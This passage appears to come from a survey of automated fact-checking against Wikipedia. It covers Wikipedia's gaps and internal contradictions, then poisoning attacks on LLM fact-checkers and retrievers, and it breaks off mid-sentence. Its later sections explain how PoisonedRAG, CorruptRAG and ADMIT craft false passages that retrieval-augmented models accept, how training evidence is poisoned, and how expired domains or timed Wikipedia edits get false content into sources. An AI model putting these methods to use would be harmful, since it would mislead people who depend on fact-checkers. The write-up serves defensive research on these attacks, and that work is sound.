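When the researchers checked the 26 apparent contradictions the program had flagged, they found by hand that 24 came from matching a name to the wrong item, so at most two pointed to a real error. For *Hamlet*, the search had returned the 1948 film, so the check on Shakespeare's authorship failed.

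Garrido-Merchán and Puente report a corrected accuracy of 96.8% (60 of 62 facts). This includes 24 facts that the program rejected but they confirmed by hand, and excludes 14 that the program couldn't find or check. Out of all 76 facts, they confirmed 78.9%, and the program alone confirmed 47.4%. GPT-4.1 may well have been right nearly every time, since the subjects are very famous, but an automatic checker would have rejected a third of its facts.

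Success also depended on the type of fact. The program confirmed 20 of 21 birth and death years and 9 of 18 statements about who wrote a work. It confirmed none of the 9 statements about who influenced whom, because Wikidata has few records of influence. These counts are rough, as the breakdown covers only 67 facts and doesn't quite add up to the overall totals.

### What Wikipedia leaves out

A person's Wikipedia article can omit most of what is known about them. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tested five training methods meant to make a model more truthful, using a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The resulting models wrote short biographies, and an automatic scorer called VeriScore checked each claim against ten web search results. The researchers then checked the same claims against the person's article in a 2023 copy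 of English Wikipedia.

Wikipedia supported only about two fifths of the claims that the web supported, even though everyone in this comparison had a Wikipedia article. The web also supported nearly all the claims that Wikipedia supported. For the untrained model, the average share of supported claims fell from 35.1% to 14.0% when Wikipedia replaced the web. The change of source also changed how the methods ranked. FactGRPO scored slightly below the untrained model on web evidence and significantly above it on Wikipedia.

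The two-fifths figure depends partly on how the program searched each article. It used keyword retrieval over 25-word passages, which can easily miss a fact stated in different words. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the claims without seeing the program's verdicts. Where the two agreed, they confirmed 78% of the "not supported" verdicts based on Wikipedia and 76% of the "supported" ones. The true share could be higher or lower than two fifths, but these errors are probably too small to explain the gap between Wikipedia and the web.

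In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) looked at how coverage changes as subjects become more obscure. They had GPT-5-mini write roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory. The model started with the American engineer Vannevar Bush and took new subjects from the links in each article. Subjects many links away from Bush tend to be obscure.

The researchers then checked up to ten claims from each of a sample of articles. They fetched the Wikipedia article using only the subject's name, so that the model's text couldn't influence the choice of evidence. They used a smaller model, GPT-4.1 nano, to judge the claims. The last three columns below cover only subjects that have a Wikipedia article.

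| Links from the starting article | Subjects with a Wikipedia article | Supported | Refuted | Not enough information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 92% | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| 4 | 67% | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| 6 | 51% | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |

The first row covers only ten articles, but the trend in the others is clear. As subjects become more obscure, Wikipedia settles far fewer claims, while the share it refutes hardly changes.

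The data don't establish Saeed and Razniewski's conclusion that the model doesn't state more falsehoods about obscure subjects and that the evidence just doesn't cover what it knows. Wikipedia can refute a claim only if it contains something incompatible with it, and it rarely mentions where a minor engineer went to school. An invented school would therefore be labelled "not enough information". At six links, anywhere from 56% to 99% of the claims could be true, even if every verdict in the table is correct. In *LLMPEDIA*, a second paper that presents the project's website, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) say more carefully that the evidence can't distinguish obscure knowledge from plausible invention.

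The refuted column is also the least reliable. A human annotator reviewed 99 of the Wikipedia verdicts, 33 of each kind, and judged only 24 of the claims to be refuted. At least 9 of the 33 "refuted" verdicts were therefore wrong in the annotator's view.

Wikipedia covers some subjects better than others. Saeed and Razniewski also had models write articles on chosen topics. English Wikipedia covered 83.0% of the subjects that a DeepSeek model wrote about for the US civil rights movement, and 70.3% of those for Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia. The share of unverifiable claims was 17.4% for the first topic and 24.8% for the second, while Wikipedia refuted 2.3% of the claims on each topic. A checker that counted every unverifiable claim as false would rate the articles on Dutch colonisation as clearly less accurate, mostly because English Wikipedia covers the region less.

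### The comparison with Grokipedia

In 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by a language model, as a rival to Wikipedia. xAI hasn't published how it produces the articles. Saeed and Razniewski took the 1,000 most-edited English Wikipedia articles that also exist on Grokipedia and had GPT-5-mini write versions from memory. They checked claims from both sets, first against Wikipedia and then against 133 selected websites that excluded Wikipedia.

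| Evidence | Encyclopedia | Supported | Refuted | Not enough information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | LLMpedia | 86.0% | 0.8% | 13.3% |
| Wikipedia | Grokipedia | 79.1% | 1.8% | 19.1% |
| Selected websites | LLMpedia | 76.3% | 0.7% | 23.0% |
| Selected websites | Grokipedia | 73.4% | 1.7% | 24.9% |

Grokipedia did worse than LLMpedia on every measure, although its wording is much closer to Wikipedia's. Its average TF-IDF similarity to the matching Wikipedia article was 0.493, compared with 0.256 for LLMpedia. An article can evidently reuse much of Wikipedia's wording and still contain claims that Wikipedia doesn't support.

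One weakness of the comparison is that Saeed and Razniewski were testing a rival to their own system. Another is that Grokipedia's articles average 7,376 words, against 2,016 for Wikipedia's, so a sample of ten claims is more likely to include details that Wikipedia lacks. That would lower the supported share even if Grokipedia made no errors. The refuted share is better evidence of error, and it was about twice as high for Grokipedia with both kinds of evidence. But the difference is only one percentage point, and the human annotator overturned "refuted" verdicts more often than any other kind.

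The results also can't show whether Grokipedia is more or less accurate than Wikipedia, because Saeed and Razniewski used Wikipedia as the standard of truth in one half of the test and excluded it from the other.

### Contradictions within Wikipedia

A fact-checker usually stops searching when it finds a passage that settles the claim, which assumes that the rest of the source agrees with that passage. In November 2024, Wikipedia's article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer said that his colleague Lúcio Costa was 29 in 1936. Costa's own article gave his date of birth as 27 February 1902, which would make him 34. A checker would support or refute a claim that he was 29 depending on which article it found.

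Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, estimated how common such contradictions are. They call a fact $f$ from a corpus $C$ inconsistent if some set of passages $E$ in the corpus refutes it:

$$\text{inconsistent}(f)\iff\exists\,E\subseteq C:\ \text{verdict}(E,f)=\text{refuted}.$$

Finding one set of statements in Wikipedia that contradicts a fact proves that the fact is inconsistent, but proving that it is consistent would require checking everything else in Wikipedia. The researchers therefore built CLAIRE, a language-model agent that looks for likely contradictions and passes them to people. CLAIRE uses what it reads in each search to choose the next one. It can also look up background information to tell apart people with the same name.

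The researchers drew 700 atomic facts at random from a snapshot of English Wikipedia dated 1 November 2024. CLAIRE flagged 44, and people confirmed that 23 of those really did contradict something else in the encyclopedia. That is 3.3% of the sample, and the 99% confidence interval is

$$\hat p\pm 2.576\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}=0.033\pm 0.017,$$

or 1.6% to 5.0%. Semnani and colleagues treat the estimate as a lower bound, because people checked only the flagged facts and CLAIRE may have missed other contradictions. On the other hand, nearly half of its flags were false alarms, so an automatic system that trusted them would greatly overstate the problem.

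The 3.3% is the share of Wikipedia's facts that conflict with another statement in Wikipedia, so the true error rate could be lower or higher. When two articles disagree, both statements count as inconsistent, even if one is right. Some disagreements also come from different definitions. An error that appears only once, or that several articles repeat, isn't counted.

Contradictions also affect the benchmarks built from Wikipedia. Semnani and colleagues estimate that other parts of Wikipedia contradict 7.3% of the claims labelled as supported in FEVEROUS, a successor to FEVER that includes tables as well as text. A system that finds the contradicting passage and answers "refuted" is marked wrong, even though its evidence also comes from Wikipedia.

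To test whether software can find contradictions on its own, the researchers also built a dataset called WikiCollide. They started with about 89,300 facts from Wikipedia's list of vital articles, kept those that a simple filter marked as suspicious, and had people check the remaining facts by hand. Of the final 955 facts, 34.7% are inconsistent. This percentage can't be used to estimate how common contradictions are, because the researchers filtered the facts to make contradictions more frequent.

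More than half of the contradictions in WikiCollide involve numbers, and 23% of all the contradictions are numbers that are off by one, often in a date. The contradictions were hard for automatic systems to judge. Given one inconsistent and one consistent fact at random, CLAIRE scored the inconsistent one higher 75.1% of the time, while guessing would do so 50% of the time. All the systems tended to confuse people with the same name, the same problem that led the Wikidata search to the wrong *Hamlet*. The best system used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and current models would probably do better.

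CLAIRE seems more useful as an aid to editors. In a small trial, eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more contradictions per hour with it than with search tools and chatbots of their choice.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) offers an indirect check on Wikidata's rarer facts. It measures how much language models know using 1,400 quiz questions, 557 of which came from Wikidata through SPARQL queries. Many ask for details such as the year a little-known museum or journal began. Li then removed questions with name collisions or ambiguous labels, which left 1,311.

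The 89 removed questions suggest that obscure subjects need more than a name to identify them. Li added a detail, such as a country or a year, to questions based on Wikidata so that only one item would fit. A fact-checker could do the same when it matches names to items. The 89 questions don't give an error rate for Wikidata, because they cover all of Li's sources and the problem was unclear questions, not wrong values.

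Li also dropped questions that a weaker model answered correctly and a stronger one got wrong, treating this pattern as a sign of ambiguity. This is a reasonable way to remove ambiguous questions, but it wouldn't catch a wrong value that all the models had learned.

### Whether the citations support the text

Wikipedia's editors are supposed to support their statements with sources, and a careful fact-checker could follow the citations instead of trusting the article. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (Walden, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this would work by splitting 1,485 biographies into nearly 50,000 claims from the opening sections and 100,000 from the main text.

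The opening section of a Wikipedia article summarises the rest and often has no citations, because the main text should already contain the same facts with their sources. The researchers therefore checked claims in the opening against the main text, and claims in the main text against the web pages they cite. They left out sentences whose only sources were printed or behind a paywall.

GPT-4o mini rated the support for each claim from −1 (refuted) to 1 (fully supported), and the researchers counted claims that scored 0 or below as unsupported. By this measure, the main text did not support 19.3% of the claims in the opening sections, and the cited pages did not support 26.5% of the claims in the main text. For 82% of the opening claims, the supporting sentences in the main text had no citation that the researchers could follow to a source.

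Many unsupported claims are probably true. Editors often put a person's dates and places of birth and death in the opening section and nowhere else, which breaks Wikipedia's guidelines but doesn't make the details wrong. In the main text, a claim may rest on a book that the program couldn't open. Editors also sometimes cite a source once for a whole paragraph, so the page attached to a sentence may not be the one that supports it.

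The ratings are only moderately reliable. In a pilot with 160 claims, the researchers' agreement on support was 0.54, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement rose to 0.65 when they included GPT-4o mini's ratings, so the model was about as consistent with the people as they were with one another. The ratings are reliable enough to show that a substantial share of claims lack accessible support, but the exact percentages depend on judgements that careful readers would often dispute.

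### Why "not found" doesn't mean "false"

When a program finds no support for a claim, the claim may be false, but the source may also be incomplete or the search may have missed the evidence. In an example on Saeed and Razniewski's website, GPT-5-mini wrote an article about the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a scientific society. Wikipedia supported four of ten claims from the article and refuted none. The selected websites supported five of the remaining six. A checker that treated missing evidence as refutation would have scored the article at 40% with Wikipedia alone and 90% after adding the other sites.

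A retrieval program can miss evidence even when it searches the right article. Walden and colleagues tested this with claims from articles' opening sections that had evidence in the main text. Their best first-stage retriever, ColBERTv2, placed 68.2% of the relevant sentences in its top ten results. It did much worse when the evidence was spread over several sentences, since each may look unrelated to the claim on its own.

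VeriScore had a similar weakness in the human review by Amatya and colleagues, where its "unsupported" verdicts were much less reliable than its "supported" ones. Where both reviewers agreed, they confirmed 97% of its verdicts that the web supported a claim, but only 65% of its verdicts that the web did not.

A claim's absence from a source is some evidence against it if the source would almost certainly mention it were it true. Wikipedia's list of American presidents is complete, so anyone missing from it was not a president. An article about a minor engineer, however, may not name every school the engineer attended. A program can reasonably treat a missing claim as false only where it knows that the record is complete, and Wikidata's results on influence show how incomplete a record can be.

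### When the model has already read Wikipedia

Semnani and colleagues point out that developers train language models on Wikipedia and researchers use it to supply the correct answers in tests. When a model's answer from memory matches Wikipedia, the model may simply be repeating the article, so the match is weaker confirmation than agreement between two independent sources.

Suppose that a statement in a Wikipedia article has a 95% chance of being true. Let $a$ be the chance that the model makes the same statement if it is true, and $b$ the chance that it does so if it is false. After the model agrees, the probability that the statement is true is

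$$P(\text{true}\mid\text{agreement})=\frac{0.95\,a}{0.95\,a+0.05\,b}.$$

If the model learned about the subject elsewhere, it might make the same statement as the article 80% of the time when the statement is true and 5% of the time when it is false. Agreement would then raise the probability that the statement is true from 95% to 99.7%. If the model learned the statement from the article itself, it would repeat it 80% of the time whether or not it was true, so agreement would leave the probability at 95%.

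These numbers are invented, and most real cases lie somewhere in between, since models also learn from other texts. But some of those texts copy Wikipedia, so the number of pages that agree can be misleading too. The LLMpedia audit has the same problem, because GPT-5-mini's high score on well-known subjects partly measures how well it has memorized Wikipedia. That makes the score weaker evidence that either the model or Wikipedia is right.

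Disagreement is often more useful than agreement. If a model trained on Wikipedia contradicts an article, it may be wrong, but it may also have learned from a better source or an earlier version of the page, so the article is worth checking. A model that had memorised the Niemeyer article would only repeat the age it gives for Lúcio Costa, 29. Checking that age requires a record of his birth that doesn't come from Wikipedia.

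## Laboratory attacks: adding false passages to the evidence

The errors described in the last section were accidental. To find out what deliberate falsehoods do, researchers copy a public collection of texts, add false passages to the copy and compare a system's answers before and after. These experiments don't test how an attacker would get false text into a real source, which the next section covers.

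Du, Bosselut and Manning ran an early experiment in *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems* (2022). They used a language model to write false documents and added these to the evidence. In a second test, they altered genuine documents instead. Several fact-checking systems did much worse on all three benchmarks. In *Fact-Saboteurs* (2023), Abdelnabi and Fritz classified such attacks, separating those that hide relevant evidence from those that plant misleading evidence. Both studies tested attacks on small models trained for fact-checking. Later work mostly targets large language models, which can also use information learned in training.

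### Two conditions for a successful attack

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, studied systems that answer questions from retrieved passages. Their attacker picks target questions $Q_1,\dots,Q_M$ and a false answer $R_i$ for each. If $\mathcal{D}$ is the genuine corpus and $\Gamma$ the set of false passages, the attacker wants the $\Gamma$ that achieves

$$\max_{\Gamma}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{LLM}\big(Q_i,\ \mathcal{E}_k(Q_i;\mathcal{D}\cup\Gamma)\big)=R_i\big].$$

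Here $\mathcal{E}_k$ is the set of top $k$ passages the retriever returns from the poisoned corpus, so the attacker maximises the attack success rate. For a fact-checker, a claim replaces the question and a wrong verdict replaces the false answer.

An attacker can't solve this problem directly, because that would require knowing the whole corpus and the inner workings of the model. Zou and colleagues replace it with two simpler conditions on each false passage $P$:

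$$P\in\mathcal{E}_k(Q;\mathcal{D}\cup\Gamma)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{LLM}(Q,\{P\})=R.$$

A false passage has to meet two conditions for the attack to work. The retrieval condition is that the passage ranks among the top k results. The generation condition is that a model that reads only this passage gives the false answer. These conditions can conflict. For example, a passage that just repeats the question is easy to retrieve because it is very similar to the question, but it doesn't contain the false answer.

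PoisonedRAG meets both conditions by joining two pieces of text, one for each. A language model writes the piece with the false answer, and the attacker checks it by asking a model the question with only that text as context. If the model doesn't give the false answer, the attacker generates a new text. Getting a text that worked took between one and three attempts on average.

The other piece depends on what the attacker knows. A black-box attacker has no access to the retriever and uses the question itself, since no other text is more similar to it. A white-box attacker has the retriever's parameters, which is realistic when a system uses a published retriever, and can calculate the similarity score and change words to raise it. Neither attacker can read the corpus or query the model that answers. The extra knowledge made little difference against Google's PaLM 2, where the black-box attack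 succeeded on 91% to 99% of questions and the white-box attack on 90% to 97%.

Tests with only one of the two pieces show that both conditions matter. The tests used PaLM 2 and Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with answers in Wikipedia.

| Text in each false passage | Share of retrieved passages that were false | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 100% | 3% |
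| The false answer only | 48% | 69% |
| Both | 96% | 97% |

On another question set, HotpotQA, the text with the false answer was already so similar to the question that the retriever nearly always picked it, and adding the question to the text did not help. An attacker who writes on the right subject may meet the retrieval condition without this step.

### Five false passages for five places

Zou and colleagues report an attack success rate of about 90% after adding five false passages per question to corpora of 2.7 million to 8.8 million passages. They tested 100 questions from each of three sets on eight language models, and the black-box attack succeeded on 88% to 99% of the questions.

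These figures overstate the danger to a fact-checker, because the attacker supplied five passages and the system retrieved only five. Between 89% and 100% of what the model read was false. The model had been asked to answer from the passages, and it repeated the answer that nearly all of them gave. A person with only those passages might well do the same. When the system retrieved more than five passages, some of them had to be genuine, and the attack succeeded less often.

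Two smaller problems also raise the figure. The system answered only 70% to 83% of the questions correctly before the attack, so some targets were questions it already got wrong. An attack counted as successful if the false answer appeared anywhere in the reply, even if the model mentioned it only to reject it. When the researchers checked the replies to the Natural Questions set by hand, the attack's success rate against GPT-4 fell from 97% to 92%.

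The attack was less effective on an agent that could search several times before answering, but it still succeeded on 72%, 58% and 52% of the questions in the three sets.

### One passage that calls the truth outdated

In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) allowed the attacker only one false passage per question, alongside four genuine ones. Under this limit, the black-box version of PoisonedRAG succeeded on 52% to 83% of questions, depending on the model and the question set. Their own attack, CorruptRAG, succeeded on 84% to 98%.

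In CorruptRAG, the false passage describes the correct answer as out of date and presents the false answer as the latest information. The attacker has to know the correct answer, but can usually get it by asking the system beforehand. In a second version, a language model rewrites the passage as ordinary prose. The rewrite is meant to affect related questions as well as the targeted one. The two versions had similar success rates.

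A claim that something has changed is effective because it explains away the evidence against it. Suppose ten pages name Ann Vale as the mayor of Orrin, and an eleventh, newer page reports that someone else replaced her last week. The ten older pages would name Vale whether or not that happened, so their agreement is strong evidence that she was mayor when they were written but almost no evidence about whether she still is. A model that prefers the newest page is following a sensible rule, which the attacker exploits.

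This may be why CorruptRAG did about as well when the system retrieved 30 passages as when it retrieved five. It suits facts that change, such as who runs a company or what a health agency recommends. The opening date of a bridge doesn't change, so the attacker has to claim that the accepted date was a mistake. The forgery about the Orrin Bridge described 1931 as an error in older guidebooks.

The models' answers also depended on how the false passage was laid out, not only on the conflict between old and new information. On Natural Questions, moving the question from the start of the passage to the end lowered the success rate of the attack's first version from 97% to 78%, although the content was the same and the retriever found the passage just as often.

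CorruptRAG's false passage also competed with fewer passages supporting the correct answer than "one against four" suggests. Zhang and colleagues checked the top five genuine passages for 50 of the questions, and for most questions fewer than three of the five supported the correct answer. The rest were on the subject but didn't settle the question.

### Rehearsing against a stand-in fact-checker

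The attacks described so far were designed for question answering. *ADMIT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents one designed for fact-checking, where the system is likely to find genuine evidence about the claim and has to explain its verdict. PoisonedRAG tests whether a false passage works when the model reads nothing else, while in ADMIT the model also reads passages that contradict it.

The attacker can't see which passages the real fact-checker will retrieve, so ADMIT builds a substitute set. It turns the claim into several search queries, collects web pages and cuts them into passages of up to 50 words. It discards any passage that favours the verdict the attacker wants and keeps a few, usually three, that oppose it. If the web has too little on the subject, a language model writes the opposing passages.

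A language model then writes a false passage $p$, and a stand-in verifier $\tilde f$ judges the claim $C$ from the stand-in evidence $\mathcal{R}$ and the false passage together. The attacker needs

$$\tilde f\big(C,\ \mathcal{R}\cup\{p\}\big)=V^{\text{target}},$$

where $V^{\text{target}}$ is the false verdict. If the stand-in isn't fooled, the writing model reads its verdict, works out why the passage failed and writes another. The loop runs for up to 50 attempts. ADMIT clears the model's memory of earlier attempts every few rounds, because otherwise the model kept making tiny changes to passages that had already failed.

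In a trial with 100 FEVER claims, 41 passages fooled the stand-in on the first attempt and 65 did so within five, at an average cost of 1.3 cents per success. GPT-4o was both the writer and the stand-in, but an open model, Qwen2.5-32B, did about as well. Of the nine models the researchers tried as writers, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet ever refused, for 6.5% to 23% of claims depending on the dataset.

Wu and colleagues describe the development of a passage meant to support the claim that Amsterdam is not the capital of the Netherlands. A flat denial failed because the evidence clearly contradicted it. The version that worked said that Amsterdam is the constitutional capital but stressed that the government sits in The Hague. They conclude that an attack succeeds by giving more weight to something the evidence already makes plausible. That explains the Amsterdam passage, but several of their other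 examples rely on invented announcements from real organisations, which have no basis in the evidence. Many of these, like CorruptRAG's passages, describe a recent correction or new finding.

ADMIT puts its search queries in front of the passage to meet the retrieval condition. This raised the share of false passages reaching the top five from 82% to 96%, averaged over several dense retrievers. BM25, the keyword method, retrieved all of them. The weakest result was on health claims, where one retriever retrieved only about half, probably because those claims contain typing errors and informal wording.

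Wu and colleagues tested 11 language models released between 2023 and early 2025 on 100 claims from each of four datasets: FEVER, ClimateFEVER, SciFact and HealthVer (a set of health claims). They added one to five false passages per claim and had the system retrieve either five or ten passages.

An attack counts as successful only if it turns "supported" into "refuted" or the reverse. Pushing the verdict to "not enough information" doesn't count, though it could do harm by stopping a fact-checker from confirming a true claim. In one test on FEVER, where all of the top five passages were false, counting those cases would have raised the success rate for GPT-4o from 81% to 91%. The attack's target verdict is the opposite of the system's original one, even if the original was wrong, so an attack that corrected a mistake would also count.

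Wu and colleagues also report that in every successful attack, the model's explanation fitted the false verdict. One of their examples seems to contradict this. OpenAI's o1-mini answered "refuted" to the claim that Florida is the only state bordering both the Gulf of Mexico and the Atlantic Ocean, but its explanation agreed with the claim, so a reader would notice that something had gone wrong.

### How much genuine evidence helps

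*ADMIT* reports an average success rate of 86% in its abstract, apparently from tests that added five false passages and had the system retrieve five. On average, 89% to 99% of the passages retrieved in those tests were false. The system therefore saw little genuine evidence, which is also the weakness of PoisonedRAG's 90%. When the system retrieved ten passages, about five were genuine.

| Type of model, with five false passages | Five passages retrieved | Ten passages retrieved |
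|---|---|---|
| Open models | 90% | 80% |
| Reasoning models | 86% | 67% |
| Commercial models | 84% | 65% |

The right-hand column is much more relevant to fact-checking. Averaging the detailed results for each model gives figures one to four points higher, but the pattern is the same. Reasoning models did better than open models in both columns and about as well as commercial ones. Wu and colleagues' averages therefore don't support their claim that reasoning models are more vulnerable than the other types.

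The effect of counter-evidence is clearest in the SciFact results with five passages retrieved. When the attacker added four false passages, one genuine passage remained. Adding a fifth false passage pushed it out in nearly every case.

| Verifier | Four false, one genuine | Five false |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 62% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54% | 95% |
| o1-mini | 56% | 92% |

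Going from one false passage to four raised GPT-4o's rate by only 12 points, from 44% to 56%. Removing the last genuine passage raised it by another 39 points, to 95%. A single genuine passage among four false ones was often enough for the model to keep its original verdict. On the other datasets, removing the last genuine passage raised GPT-4o's rate by less, between 5 and 18 points.

More genuine passages don't always help, though. With one false passage among five, the attack succeeded against GPT-4o on FEVER 43% of the time. Adding five genuine passages left that rate almost unchanged, at 44%, and raised the rate for Qwen2.5-32B from 52% to 69%. This is probably because lower-ranked passages are less relevant to the claim. For a SciFact claim about eczema in infants, some of the evidence the researchers print is about calcium inside cells. Such a passage is genuine but isn't counter-evidence,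 and counting it as such would make a system seem better protected than it is.

GPT-4o's figures on FEVER, with ten passages retrieved, are well below the 86% average. The same tests included the two earlier attacks, adapted to claims.

| Attack on GPT-4o, FEVER claims | One false passage of ten | Five false passages of ten |
|---|---|---|
| ADMIT | 44% | 63% |
| PoisonedRAG | 19% | 49% |
| CorruptRAG | 16% | 31% |

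Each figure comes from 100 claims, so the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. ADMIT also used GPT-4o as its stand-in, so the attacker had already practiced on the model it was attacking. Even so, the attack succeeded less often against GPT-4o than against most of the other models. Its success rate was lower still against Gemini 2.0 Flash, at 30% with one false passage and 50% with five.

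CorruptRAG succeeded on at least 84% of questions in its original tests on GPT-4o but on only 16% of these claims. The drop has several possible causes, which the experiments don't separate. FEVER's claims come from popular Wikipedia pages, so GPT-4o may have learned many of the facts in training. The system in these tests also read twice as many passages. Finally, a verifier is given the claim and has to decide between two sides, while a model answering a question may just pick out whatever looks like an answer.

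On the other three datasets, a single CorruptRAG passage fooled GPT-4o more often than a single ADMIT passage did: 24% against 21% on HealthVer, 50% against 48% on SciFact and 49% against 40% on Climate-FEVER. These differences could be due to chance, but with only one passage, rehearsal showed no advantage here over simply claiming that the facts have changed. ADMIT's advantage came mainly from adding more passages. With five, it fooled GPT-4o 59% to 82% of the time on these datasets, while CorruptRAG gained only 1 point on SciFact, 7 on HealthVer and 9 on Climate-FEVER.

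ADMIT's success also varied with what the model remembered. Wu and colleagues sorted claims by whether the model's answer from memory, its verdict with genuine evidence and the dataset's label agreed. The attack succeeded on 52% of claims where all three agreed and on 75% where memory and evidence disagreed. Where neither memory nor evidence settled the claim, a situation that resembles a data void, it succeeded on 98%. That last figure isn't fully comparable, because the original verdict on those claims was "not enough information", so the attack only had to produce a definite verdict rather than overturn one. Still, the results suggest that obscure claims are much easier targets than the famous facts that fill benchmarks such as FEVER.

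All these verifiers judged passages by their text alone. A real fact-checker may also know who published a page and when, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. An announcement supposedly made by a health agency looks less convincing on an unknown website. But an attacker who can edit a trusted source benefits from its reputation, and the experiments don't test that either.

### What a poisoning rate measures

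Wu and colleagues stress that ADMIT works at a poisoning rate of 0.93 in a million, which is the five passages for one claim divided by the 5.4 million passages in the FEVER corpus. This rate makes the attack sound harder than it is, because a false passage competes only with others on the same subject, as it does on the open web. Adding another five million articles about football would halve the poisoning rate for a claim about vaccines without making the attack any harder.

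Results across the four datasets support the same point. SciFact has only 5,183 passages, so five false ones amount to about 965 in a million, a thousand times the rate on FEVER. In both cases the attacker writes five passages about one claim. With ten passages retrieved, GPT-4o gave the false verdict on 82% of SciFact claims and 63% of FEVER claims. The proportion of false passages differed a thousandfold but success differed only modestly, and even that difference may come from the types of claim.

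The rate also depends on how many target claims the researchers count. Five passages for each of 100 FEVER claims come to 500 passages, or about 92 in a million. The larger total makes no difference to someone checking one of those claims, as long as the search doesn't return passages written for the others. When Wu and colleagues added the passages for all their claims at once, almost none turned up for the wrong claim. But when they replaced the specific search queries with broad keywords such as "COVID-19", passages written for other claims turned up for 26% of the HealthVer claims. An attacker with a general message can therefore use one passage for several claims.

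The share of retrieved passages that are false is a better measure of how much false evidence the verifier receives. In ADMIT's strongest test with ten passages, this share was about half. Neither figure measures how hard it is to get five passages into the corpus and keep them there.

### Poisoned training evidence

Qazi and colleagues also wrote five false sentences per claim, but they report much higher poisoning rates, 3.1% and 7.4%, because they did this for every claim in the training data at once. They wrote 8,060 sentences for the 1,612 training claims in RAWFC and 50,325 for the 10,065 in LIAR-RAW. Both datasets pair political and news claims with sentences from web reports. RAWFC uses three verdicts and LIAR-RAW uses six.

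A language model, Gemma 3, wrote the sentences, which always favoured the wrong verdict. They supported false claims, disputed true ones and made half-true claims seem either more true or more false than they were. Qazi and colleagues then trained a small verifier, DeBERTa, on the claims together with whatever the retriever found in the poisoned corpus.

The evidence for the test claims was clean, so the damage came from what the verifier had learned, unlike in PoisonedRAG or ADMIT. Its training data repeatedly paired true claims, labeled "true", with confident denials, and false claims, labeled "false", with confident support. The verifier probably learned to give evidence too little weight, or even to conclude the opposite of what it supported, and then made the same mistake with genuine evidence.

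The largest relative loss in F1 score was 46.9%, from 0.280 to 0.148, on LIAR-RAW with ten passages retrieved. The verifier was poor before the attack, and afterward it did no better than random guessing among six labels. On RAWFC, the largest relative loss was 15.2%, and one configuration lost only 1.1%.

Those figures come from a single training run per configuration. In a related experiment, Qazi and colleagues trained verifiers five times. On LIAR-RAW, average F1 fell by 48% with one retriever and 50% with another, so the loss there is clearly real. On RAWFC, it fell by about 7%, which is close to the normal variation between runs.

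The attack probably had a larger effect on LIAR-RAW for two reasons. More of its retrieved training sentences were false, up to 35.2% compared with at most 17.4% on RAWFC. Its six labels are also close in meaning, so a small influence can change a verdict from "mostly true" to "half true", which counts as an error just as a complete reversal would.

The attacker in this experiment has to know which claims a developer will train on and how they are labeled, and then place five sentences about each claim where the developer will collect them. Published fact-checks make the first part easier, since anyone can read the claims and verdicts. A developer who uses a general language model as the verifier, without training it on claims and retrieved evidence, would avoid this kind of damage. That verifier could still encounter false passages when it checks a claim, which is what ADMIT tests.

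## Measurements of access: edits, snapshots and expired domains

Outside the laboratory, an attacker has to get false text into a source that other people maintain. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues measured how hard this is for lists of web addresses and for Wikipedia's regular snapshots. They studied training data, but the Wikipedia results also matter for fact-checkers that search a snapshot.

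### Buying an expired address

Many large image datasets contain only web addresses and captions, so users must download the images themselves, often years after the list was published. By then, some of the domains may have expired and someone else may have registered them. If a new owner replaces the images, people who use the list see different content from what its compilers saw. Carlini and colleagues call this a split-view attack.

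They looked up the domains in ten such datasets and checked which of the expired ones were for sale. For less than $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset, which is roughly 40,000 of the 400 million or so listed in LAION-400M. With $1,000, the share ranged from about 0.02% to 0.79%, though the paper's table gives slightly lower figures. The $60 that Qazi and colleagues cite comes from this part of the study and is the price of domain names, not of editing Wikipedia, which is free.

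Expired domains hosted a larger share of the images in older lists, with 6.48% in PubFig (2010) and 0.71% in LAION-400M (2021). New lists are vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M was released, $1,000 would have bought expired domains hosting 0.1% of its images, because collecting the addresses had taken nearly a year and some domains had expired in the meantime.

To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains for each one and logged the requests. The researchers returned only error messages, but over six months more than 800 downloads would have picked up whatever they had put there. They also checked two of the datasets for signs that someone had already used the attack and found none. The closest case was a domain whose new owner answered every image request with an advertisement.

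Carlini and colleagues tested the harm on a private copy of LAION-400M. For each of ten target pictures, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and then trained an image-recognition model on the altered data. The model misidentified six of the ten pictures in the way they had planned. This is good evidence that altering a tiny share of a dataset can be enough to manipulate a model, but the test used images, and false text in a fact-checker's evidence works quite differently.

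The conference's reviewers objected that the attack works only on datasets that lack standard protection against altered files. Carlini and colleagues replied that large datasets almost never had this protection, and that three more had appeared without it since they first published their results.

### Timing an edit to Wikipedia

Wikipedia forbids crawlers from copying the live site and offers snapshots instead. An attacker can time a false edit so that the snapshot program copies it before volunteers revert it, which Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning.

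At the time of the study, the English edition made a snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month. Copying took nearly a day, and several programs worked through the articles in order of their ID numbers at a steady pace. If $t_0$ is the start of a snapshot and $t_i$ the time at which a program copies article $i$, then

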